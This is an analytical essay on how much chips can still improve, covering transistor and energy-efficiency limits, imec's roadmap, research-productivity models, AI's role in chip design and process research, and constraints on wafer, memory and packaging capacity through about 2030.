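Chips could probably become about a hundred times as energy-efficient as today's before reaching physical limits, though that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Density has less room to improve, and the best-known industry roadmap projects that logic will become only about three times denser by 2038.

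### What gets harder as transistors shrink

A transistor's gate controls the current through its channel. If the channel is very short, the gate loses control of part of it. Electrons can also tunnel, passing through a barrier they don't have the energy to climb over. Both effects make the transistor leak current when it is off. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) puts silicon's limit at a gate length of about 10 nanometres. A thinner channel is easier to control, but defects at the surface of very thin silicon slow the electrons down.

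Leakage has previously seemed likely to stop chips from improving. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected it to use more power than the computing itself by the end of the decade. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that if Nvidia's H100 used older, flat transistors, its 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. In the 2010s chipmakers switched to FinFETs, transistors whose gate covers three sides of the channel. By the same calculation, 80 billion of these would leak about a hundredth of a watt in total.

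Wires have been harder to improve. As a wire gets thinner, its resistance rises faster than its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change its voltage) falls, so signals take longer to get through. Capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Power may also cross 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches a transistor, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), and some of it turns into heat on the way.

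Heat has limited the speed of ordinary chips since Dennard scaling ended, and stacking circuits makes the problem worse. Two layers of circuits give off twice as much heat as one over the same area, and heat from the buried layer has to escape through the other layer.

Random variation between transistors comes from the size of atoms. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half a nanometre, so a 10-nanometre gate is only about 20 repeats long, and an error of one repeat changes its length by 5%. A single stray charge also has a larger effect on a smaller transistor. Designers have to allow for the worst transistors among billions, often by running the whole chip at a higher voltage than most transistors need.

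Moving data already takes far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip and 5,000 for reading one bit from DRAM. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 530 times as much energy as calculating with it. Smaller transistors don't reduce the energy needed to fetch data by much, because the memory is still just as far away.

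### The roadmap to 2041

Imec, a Belgian research institute, develops future manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML. For each node, its 2026 roadmap lists the spacing between gates and the height of a standard cell (a ready-made block of logic). The density column below uses the product of the two as a rough measure of area. The dates and dimensions come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

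| Node | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

A 3.2-fold gain in 12 years is a doubling about every seven years. At Moore's pace, density would rise 64-fold in that time.

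Even these dates may be optimistic. An earlier version of the roadmap put the A2 node in 2036, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. Imec now expects A2 around 2041. Wccftech reports a roadmap with A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043.

**Gate-all-around transistors** are already in production at N2 and Intel's 18A. The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, which reduces leakage further. Designers can choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones to save power. Imec expects this design to last through A10.

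**Backside power delivery** moves the power wiring to the underside of the wafer, which shortens its route and leaves more space on top for signal wiring. Intel already sells chips that use it. TSMC will introduce it with its delayed A16 node, which improves on N2P by at most 10% in speed and 10% in density. Those modest gains are a fair guide to how much backside power helps. TSMC plans to add it to its A14 generation in 2029, in a version called A12.

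**High-NA (numerical aperture) EUV** machines collect light over a wider angle than ordinary EUV machines and can print features 8 nanometres wide instead of 13, so one exposure can replace several. But each machine costs about $380 million, roughly twice as much, and prints half the area at a time, because its optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A very large AI chip would need two exposures that join up precisely.

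*Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Intel began shipping laptop processors with some layers printed with High-NA EUV, the first high-volume logic chips to use the technology. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that yields for those layers match those of ordinary EUV.

In September, TSMC (2026) announced that it intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, about two years later than imec's roadmap assumes. In June, TSMC's C.C. Wei had said the cost was still too high for production, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first node. TSMC and ASML also want to double the width of the masks by 2033, which would remove the need to join exposures.

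**Stacked transistors**, or CFETs (complementary field-effect transistors), are due at A7. They stack the two types of transistor used in logic circuits, which now sit side by side. Intel says its experiments shrank logic by 30–50%, according to Always Be Curious, but density on imec's roadmap rises by only about 22% from A10 to A7. Most of the benefit would come at A5 and A3.

Speed may not improve at all. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations in which a small test circuit at the A7 node was no faster than at the older N2 node, and it reached that speed only after engineers reduced its unwanted capacitance. Keeping that speed at the later A5 and A3 nodes would take further changes to the transistor.

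Imec has made working CFETs, but they are far from ready for production. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistors increased their current fivefold and raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45% to 85%. That is still too low for a commercial chip, which needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work.

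**Two-dimensional materials** could replace silicon in transistor channels around 2041. A layer of molybdenum disulfide, for example, is three atoms thick, so the gate can control all of it, and electrons still move through it well. Researchers built a simple 1-bit processor from such materials in 2017 and have since made more complex ones. Trakarnvanich and colleagues would count these transistors as better than silicon if they matched or beat it on at least three of five measures with a gate shorter than 10 nanometres, but no published device has done so.

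**3D stacking** adds whole layers of circuits. AMD already sells processors with an extra memory die on top, and TSMC plans to stack A14 dies on each other in 2029. Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025) see no proven transistor design that could follow the CFET, so in *CMOS 2.0* they propose taking stacking much further. They would split a processor into thin layers for dense logic, memory and long-distance wiring, and make each layer with the process that suits it best.

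Stacking layers would mainly help by greatly shortening the distance data travels. The layers would need very dense connections, and researchers have demonstrated bonds 400 nanometres apart. Heat could limit the number of layers, and engineers don't yet have the design software. Stacking also does little to lower the cost per transistor, since a factory still has to process every layer.

### The minimum energy of computing

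In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible compared with their other uncertainties. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joule minimum.

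Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap. One operation switches many transistors, and each needs a safety margin against random heat. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is about e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. With a barrier at Landauer's minimum, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. Raising the barrier to 40 kT cuts the chance to about four in a billion billion. Chips also have to charge their wires, and they lose nearly all of that energy as heat when a signal changes.

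Ho and colleagues estimated the lowest energy such a chip could reach by adding the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They left out leakage after finding that it would be negligible unless voltages were extremely low. For everything else they chose a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors switched and as many wires charged per 4-bit operation, and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. A simulation then drew values at random from these ranges.

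The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, the central estimate is 207 times the H100's energy efficiency.

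### How many years are left?

A 200-fold gain is about 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200). At one doubling every two years, that takes about 15 years from the H100's launch in 2022. The table shows how much this estimate changes with the assumptions. Its last column uses the recent pace of about 20% a year at a fixed precision, which doubles efficiency every 3.8 years.

| Assumption | Possible gain over the H100 | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, at 20% a year |
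|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 207x | 15 | 29 |
| One standard deviation higher | 1,040x | 20 | 38 |
| One standard deviation lower | 41x | 11 | 20 |
| Wires and voltage only as good as an industry forecast for 2037 | 11x | 7 | 13 |
| Minimum of 100 femtojoules per operation | 7x | 6 | 11 |

The 11-fold figure comes from putting that forecast's values into the formula, with 300 wires per operation, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. In the forecast, capacitance doesn't improve, the voltage is 0.6 volts and gates are 38 nanometres apart. Most of the 207-fold gain therefore depends on improvements to wires and voltage that the industry didn't expect by 2037. Physics may still allow better values than these, because the forecast is a prediction about engineering.

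The 100-femtojoule minimum comes from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). The paper cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources for it. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out to only 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so 100 femtojoules is probably not a physical limit.

Nvidia has already achieved some of this improvement. Its B200 performs about 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for efficiency to improve about 130-fold. That is seven doublings, which would take 14 years from 2025 at one doubling every two years, or 27 years at 20% a year.

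The B200 does about 10 trillion 4-bit operations per joule without skipping zeros, so the central estimate leaves room for a 470-fold gain. That is more than at 16 bits because the B200 is only about 4.5 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while Ho and colleagues assumed a 16-fold difference in energy. Better 4-bit circuits might close some of that gap, but the energy used by wires and memory doesn't fall 16-fold when numbers get four times shorter.

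Physics is therefore unlikely to stop efficiency gains before the late 2030s, and at the recent pace chips might not reach the limit until the 2050s. Splitting Infinity's essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* gives a similar figure of 25 to 30 more years of progress, but it relies on a judgement about the industry's history and includes no calculation.

Computing could keep getting cheaper for a while after chips stop becoming more energy-efficient. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall 11-fold, from about $33,000 to $3,000. Any further reduction would need cheaper electricity.

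### Alternatives to ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which is designed to recover the energy in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. When a circuit charges a wire gradually, the energy lost is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, so charging ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much. In principle, a reversible computer could go below Landauer's bound, because it doesn't erase bits. But it would run more slowly, so an operator would need more chips to do the same work, which makes little sense while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity. Ho and colleagues also consider the technique very hard to build into ordinary digital chips.

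Light is more useful for moving data than for calculating. Splitting Infinity's essay points out that optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, and that several startups have switched from optical computers to optical links. Those links are close to widespread use. TSMC planned to start production in 2026 of a version inside the chip package, which it says is twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module on the circuit board.

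Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and sending signals only when something changes. Intel's Loihi 2 does 16 trillion operations per second per watt, according to Katti and colleagues, while Nvidia's H100 does 5.65 trillion. The advantage is less than threefold, and the two chips do different kinds of work. Neuromorphic chips are also hard to program and train. Katti and colleagues expect them to be useful first in robots and sensors, and think they are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's processors in data centres any time soon.

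## Could AI researchers keep Moore's law going?

Physics leaves room for chips to improve, but finding the improvements has taken more and more research. AI systems able to do this research could multiply the number of researchers within a few years. The best-known evidence on what that might achieve is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Even so, the paper's numbers imply that extra research improves chips far more than it improves most other technologies.

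### How research effort relates to growth

The 18-fold figure is based on research spending, converted into a number of researchers. In a working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If firms have to hire less talented people as they expand, those people earn less and so count for less. The total also includes spending on equipment and materials, which is converted in the same way.

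By this measure, the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Each effective researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity halved about every ten years.

The estimated increase in research effort depends on which spending is included. Chip companies also research other things, and semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's budget by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose only eightfold. Another way of treating the conglomerates gave a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that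 figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

The model behind these numbers is short:

growth rate of A = constant × S × A^(−β)

A is the quality of chips, measured here by transistors per chip, and S is research effort. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as chips improve. If growth is steady, S must be rising just fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β), so β is the ratio of the two growth rates:

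β = growth rate of S / growth rate of A = 6.8% / 35% = about 0.2

Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.4 for the whole American economy, where research effort grew several times faster than productivity. In chips, research effort grew only a fifth as fast as the number of transistors.

Suppose research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. Growth in transistor counts at first jumps from 35% to 350% a year, and the doubling time falls from two years to about ten weeks. Research then gets harder as chips improve, so growth halves each time A rises by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 32 when β is 0.2. Growth would return to 35% only once chips had 100,000 times as many transistors. In the wider economy, growth would halve each time productivity rose by 23%, and would return to its old rate once productivity had roughly doubled.

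Other estimates find similar returns for computing per dollar, which matters more to AI developers than transistor count. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), each doubling of hardware research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5.2 doublings, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on an earlier estimate from graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022. A β of 0.2 also means five doublings per doubling of effort (1/0.2 = 5).

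### Did chip research really get harder?

The main published criticism of the study is an essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* They object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The historical data fit both definitions equally well.

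This is a fair complaint about the study's title, but it doesn't affect forecasts. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by A gives the number of transistors added per year instead of the percentage, and the prediction for a tenfold increase in effort stays the same.

Guzey and colleagues' second objection does affect the forecast. They start with the eightfold increase and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells. They then suppose that the best people moved into software, leaving the average researcher a quarter as productive, which removes the rest of the increase. Including the effects of companies becoming older and more bureaucratic produces a decrease. They intend this only to show how fragile the figure is, and say they find it implausible that the required effort really stayed constant.

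But if they are even partly right, β is below 0.2. An eightfold increase in effort gives a β of 0.14, and a fourfold increase gives 0.09. AI labour would then look even more powerful, because past gains would have taken less extra research. The better reasons to doubt the extrapolation concern the effects of a sudden increase in effort and what that effort consists of.

### Why the extrapolation fails

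The model's predictions for the next few nodes show that it leaves out the time needed to make and test chips. Imec's roadmap has logic density rising 3.2-fold in 12 years. With ten times the research effort and the historical starting rate, the model predicts the same gain in four and a half months. A wafer takes about three months to go through the fab, so researchers would have little time to learn from one full test before starting the next.

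The model also does not include physical limits. In the example, A can rise 100,000-fold before growth returns to normal, but the best estimate is that energy efficiency can improve only about 130-fold further. If A stood for energy efficiency, ten times the effort would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

Transistor density has already grown more slowly than the model predicts. TSMC's N2 logic is roughly ten times as dense as its N16 logic, which entered production around the time the data end. With β at 0.2, a tenfold gain should have slowed growth only from 35% to about 22% a year, even if research effort had stopped rising in 2014. But between N5 and N2, logic density grew about 12% a year. Transistors per chip grew faster, partly because chipmakers used more silicon in each one.

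A sudden increase in research effort may also achieve less than a gradual one. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and a team that suddenly grows tenfold may not have ten times as many good projects. Economists allow for this by raising S to a power λ below one. Bloom and colleagues used a λ of one in their main results, partly because a gradual increase should cause less duplication. They accepted that duplication could well be a problem if research doubled within a year, and AI labour could grow much faster than that.

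The history of chips isn't enough to determine λ, because when effort and quality both grow steadily, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which is about five. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the past as well as a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.08, but the two pairs imply very different effects from a sudden jump in effort. *GATE* starts from a λ of 0.4, and an adjustment for the human part of research reduces it to 0.14.

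For half a century, research budgets paid for laboratories, machines and test wafers as well as salaries. The 18-fold increase includes all of these, but AI would multiply only the cognitive work. Forethought accepts that counting only cognitive inputs would reduce the five doublings, though it still expects more than one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI software, where research effort and computing power grew together, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from each.

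Suppose thinking and physical experiments contribute equally, so that doubling both doubles effective effort but doubling only one multiplies it by 1.4. Ten times as much thinking would then multiply effective effort by the square root of ten, or 3.2. The table compares this case with the others. Its last column starts from TSMC's roadmap, on which logic density takes about a decade to double.

| Effect of a tenfold increase in AI research labour | Initial speed-up | Doubling time, starting from 2 years | Doubling time, starting from 10 years |
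|---|---|---|---|
| No duplication (λ = 1) | 10x | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| Some duplication (λ = 0.75) | 5.6x | 4.3 months | 1.8 years |
| Half of research is physical | 3.2x | 7.6 months | 3.2 years |
| *GATE*'s first exponent (λ = 0.4) | 2.5x | 9.6 months | 4.0 years |
| *GATE*'s adjusted exponent (λ = 0.14) | 1.4x | 17 months | 7.2 years |

Even these speed-ups depend on extra thinking always being useful. If each discovery needs a fixed number of experiments and the laboratories are already at full capacity, more thinking won't speed up discovery until somebody builds more laboratories.

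Measuring quality by the performance of Nvidia's processors, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found has outpaced Moore's law, makes research look more productive than measuring it by transistor density. Much of the difference comes from one-off design changes, though. The model can't describe the recent rise in cost per transistor, because any research effort in it always raises quality.

The historical returns are therefore good evidence that more effort in chip research produces more progress, but weak evidence about how fast AI could advance the field. AI's record so far in each kind of chip research is more useful for judging that.

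### AI in chip design

Google's work on chip placement is the most famous example and the most disputed. Before engineers can wire up a chip, they have to decide where to put its large blocks, such as memories. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained an AI system to place the blocks one at a time and rewarded it for layouts with short wires and little congestion. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who take months.

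Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt Google's chip-layout method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, and a commercial tool both generally did better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the critics had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method depends on, and had used much less computing power. Google has continued to use the system for its own AI chips, which suggests the layouts are good enough for real products but doesn't prove that the method beats the best alternatives.

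The dispute matters less to the future of chips than it might seem, because it is about which program places blocks best, and both sides agree that computers can do this well. Design engineers have relied on automated tools for decades, so a better one continues an old trend. Placement is also only one part of chip design.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works on the circuits themselves. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. Applied to the code describing an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, it removed some unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google planned to include the change in a future chip. However, AlphaEvolve's developers noted that an ordinary design tool used later in the process had independently found the same saving. The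 result shows that a language model can safely improve a circuit that experts had already optimised, but the change probably made almost no difference to the finished chip.

A larger opportunity is verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification before it is manufactured. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 industry study in which project teams peaked at an average of over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers. The designers also spent about half their time on verification. Verification therefore took the equivalent of about 20 of 26 engineers, or 77% of the work. The true share is uncertain because teams don't stay at their peak size for the whole project.

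If AI did all the verification, the human effort in a project would fall by a factor of about four. If it made verification five times faster and changed nothing else, total effort would fall by a factor of 2.6. Project time would fall by less, because some steps have to wait for others.

Verification suits AI because much of it is programming. Engineers write test programs, run them on a simulated chip, trace failures to their causes and repair the design, and researchers have applied language models to each of these tasks. The simulator also gives quick feedback before any chip is made. But the same survey, published this month, lists correctness, made-up output and industrial-scale designs as significant challenges. A model that writes both the design and its test can also repeat a mistake, such as misreading the specification, so that the test misses it. Missed bugs are so expensive that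 a design team needs very strong evidence before it stops checking the AI's work.

### AI in process research

Making a denser chip also requires new manufacturing steps, which engineers have to test on real silicon. For example, an engineer developing a plasma etch, which uses an electrically charged gas to remove material, has to choose the pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. There may be trillions of combinations, but engineers typically try only about a hundred because each experiment costs over $1,000 in wafers, machine time and electron microscopy.

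In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at the equipment maker Lam Research turned this problem into a contest to etch a deep, narrow hole to a precise shape. Real wafers vary too much for a fair comparison, so the players used a simulator calibrated on existing data. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

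Six engineers with doctorates took part, three of them with more than seven years of experience. The best reached the target for $105,000. The engineers progressed quickly at first and then slowly, because the final adjustments had to satisfy several requirements at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one attempt continue past the engineer's cost, and it had cost $739,000 by the time it succeeded.

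Combining the expert with an algorithm worked much better. The expert ran the early experiments, narrowed the range of settings and then handed over completely. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little guidance, while handing over later wasted money on experiments that the algorithm would have chosen better.

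The algorithms' failure when working alone is weak evidence about current AI, because they had no way to use what engineers know about plasma and couldn't look at the images of the etched hole that the engineers received. A modern language model has been trained on much of the published research and can interpret images, so it might take over the expert's early role. Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential "for the foreseeable future", but suggested that building more knowledge into the algorithms would let engineers hand over to them earlier.

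Some of that knowledge will be hard to get. Forethought points out that much expertise in chip technology passes directly from experienced researchers to new ones, and that these researchers don't work at AI companies. A model trained on public text would miss much of it.

The saving is a better guide to the future. In a simulation of one chipmaking step, AI halved the cost of experiments by choosing them better. A smarter system might save more, but it would still need some measurements. The effects of the settings interact in complicated ways close to the target, and Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will always need new data there.

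### How fast experiments can go

Testing a single etch is quicker than testing a whole process. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a batch of wafers at 16 nanometres or below may go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps, compared with 200 to 500 on older nodes. A change to one etch can spoil a layer that the fab adds weeks later. Researchers can test a few steps in isolation, but eventually they have to make complete transistors and wiring to see whether everything works together.

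If a full run takes three months, researchers can do at most four in a row each year. Suppose they currently spend another month after each run analysing the results and planning the next. AI that did this instantly would shorten the cycle from four months to three, making research a third faster. Even a more intelligent AI could not shorten the cycle further, as long as each run depends on the results of the one before.

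Fabs could get around part of this limit. They could let research wafers skip the queue for machines, though this would delay customers' wafers. They could also test many variations at once, but that takes more wafers and machine time. AI could also learn more from each run. One batch can produce 300 to 800 gigabytes of measurements, images and machine logs, of which fabs used to keep only samples or averages. A system that examined all of this data might find in one run what engineers would have needed several runs to notice. The same analysis would help with yield in production.

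Simulation could replace some experiments. It works best for circuits, because designers have accurate models of how existing transistors behave. It is less reliable for new materials and plasma processes, where the simulator needs measurements before anyone can trust it. AI could build better simulators, but it would have to test them against real wafers, especially for devices such as CFETs that nobody has yet mass-produced.

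Design, verification and circuit simulation could therefore speed up within a few years, using mostly existing AI methods and computers. Faster design would also improve chips without a new node. Between Nvidia's A100 and B200, 16-bit performance per transistor rose about 15% a year. If AI doubled that rate, growth in price-performance could rise from 30% to about 50% a year, for as long as designers kept finding such gains. Nvidia's Rubin did not improve on this measure, which suggests that further gains may be hard to find.

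The development of new transistors, materials and manufacturing processes will speed up less, perhaps by a factor of two or three before companies build more research facilities. That range is a judgement based on the cost saving in the etching contest and the time a wafer spends in the fab, and no one has measured the speedup directly. TSMC has already planned its nodes through 2029, so AI research that starts now would mostly affect density in later nodes.

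## How fast is chip-making capacity growing, and what holds it back?

Leading-edge wafer capacity is growing about 14% a year, according to the usual industry forecast, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 150% a year. The difference comes from better chips and from using wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. There will probably be no more of those wafers to divert by around 2029. For now, the main limit for both processors and memory is clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor that houses chipmaking machines. By 2030, the main limit is more likely to be the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

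### Wafers and computing power

| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all 300-millimetre fabs, 2024–28 (forecast) | 7% | 10 years |
| Capacity at 7 nanometres and below, 2024–28 (forecast) | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Capacity at 2 nanometres and below, 2025–28 (forecast) | about 36% | 2.3 years |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, during 2025 | 87% | 1.1 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |

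In June 2025 the industry association SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nanometres and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Within that forecast, capacity at the newest nodes rises from under 200,000 wafers a month to more than 500,000 (Asia Business Daily, *SEMI*). Epoch AI found that growth in computing power has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which Epoch AI estimates 16 million were running.

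SEMI's forecast is probably too low now, because TSMC has since raised its spending. In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), compared with about $40 billion spent in 2025. TSMC gives no figure for 2027, but analysts' forecasts average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张's report on the October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. Most of the wafers this money pays for will arrive in 2028 or later.

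AI computing can outgrow wafer capacity because it depends on three things that multiply:

growth in AI computing = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing per wafer

The last factor can be estimated from Nvidia's chips. The A100 has one die and the B200 has two of roughly the same size, so 16-bit speed per die rose from 310 trillion to 1,100 trillion operations per second in four and a half years, or 32% a year. With wafers growing 14% a year, AI's share has to supply the rest:

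2.5 = 1.14 × 1.66 × 1.32

Recent growth has relied even more on AI's share than this suggests. In 2022 the H100 already reached about 1,000 trillion operations per second from a single die, so Blackwell improved on it mainly by using twice as much silicon.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's 3-to-5-nanometre wafers in 2025. If that share grows 1.66-fold a year, it will reach 33% in 2027 and 91% in 2029, after which it can barely rise. Growth could stall sooner, because phones and computers will still need some leading-edge chips.

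The limit is much closer on TSMC's N3 node, which Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving to. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI could still take a little capacity from phones, which had orders for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if memory and packaging were available.

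Once the shift is over, growth can come only from the other two factors. At the rates above, sales of AI computing would grow about 50% a year and double every 20 months instead of every nine. If TSMC's spending raised wafer growth to 25% a year, sales of AI computing would grow 65% a year.

### Clean rooms, memory and packaging

TSMC has no space for more machines. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for another two years. They expected it to run its N3 lines at over 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, and to move some steps to other fabs to make room.

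TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way. 张 reports that TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years. An extra N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. In Arizona, the second fab's building is finished and engineers are installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027.

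ASML's sales show roughly where else chipmakers are equipping clean rooms. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan bought 32% of ASML's equipment by value, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. These figures include older machine types, so they overstate China's role in leading-edge production.

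Memory supply is at least as tight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the four large designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of these designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

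Shifting memory production from phones and laptops to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) yields fewer bits than it takes away, because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM. That is nearly 80% as many bits as this year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would yield only 20–27% more HBM. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM, so manufacturers have little reason to switch.

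Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. ASML says its customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. New fabs will help from then on. Micron expects its first wafers from Idaho in mid-2027 and significant shipments from a Taiwanese site in its 2028 financial year, according to upcurious's newsletter *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* ASML also expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% this year. Some reports say the shortage will last until 2030. This is possible, but the evidence doesn't show it, and it depends on how fast demand grows after the new fabs open.

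Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, but it eased quickly, as simpler constraints can. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging method, rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges). TSMC now plans its packaging around the number of N3 wafers it can make, and customers can turn to outside firms or to Intel's rival method. Packaging could become scarce again if wafer output jumped, but its growth over the past two years suggests that TSMC could expand it before a new fab was ready.

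### From one EUV machine to a gigawatt

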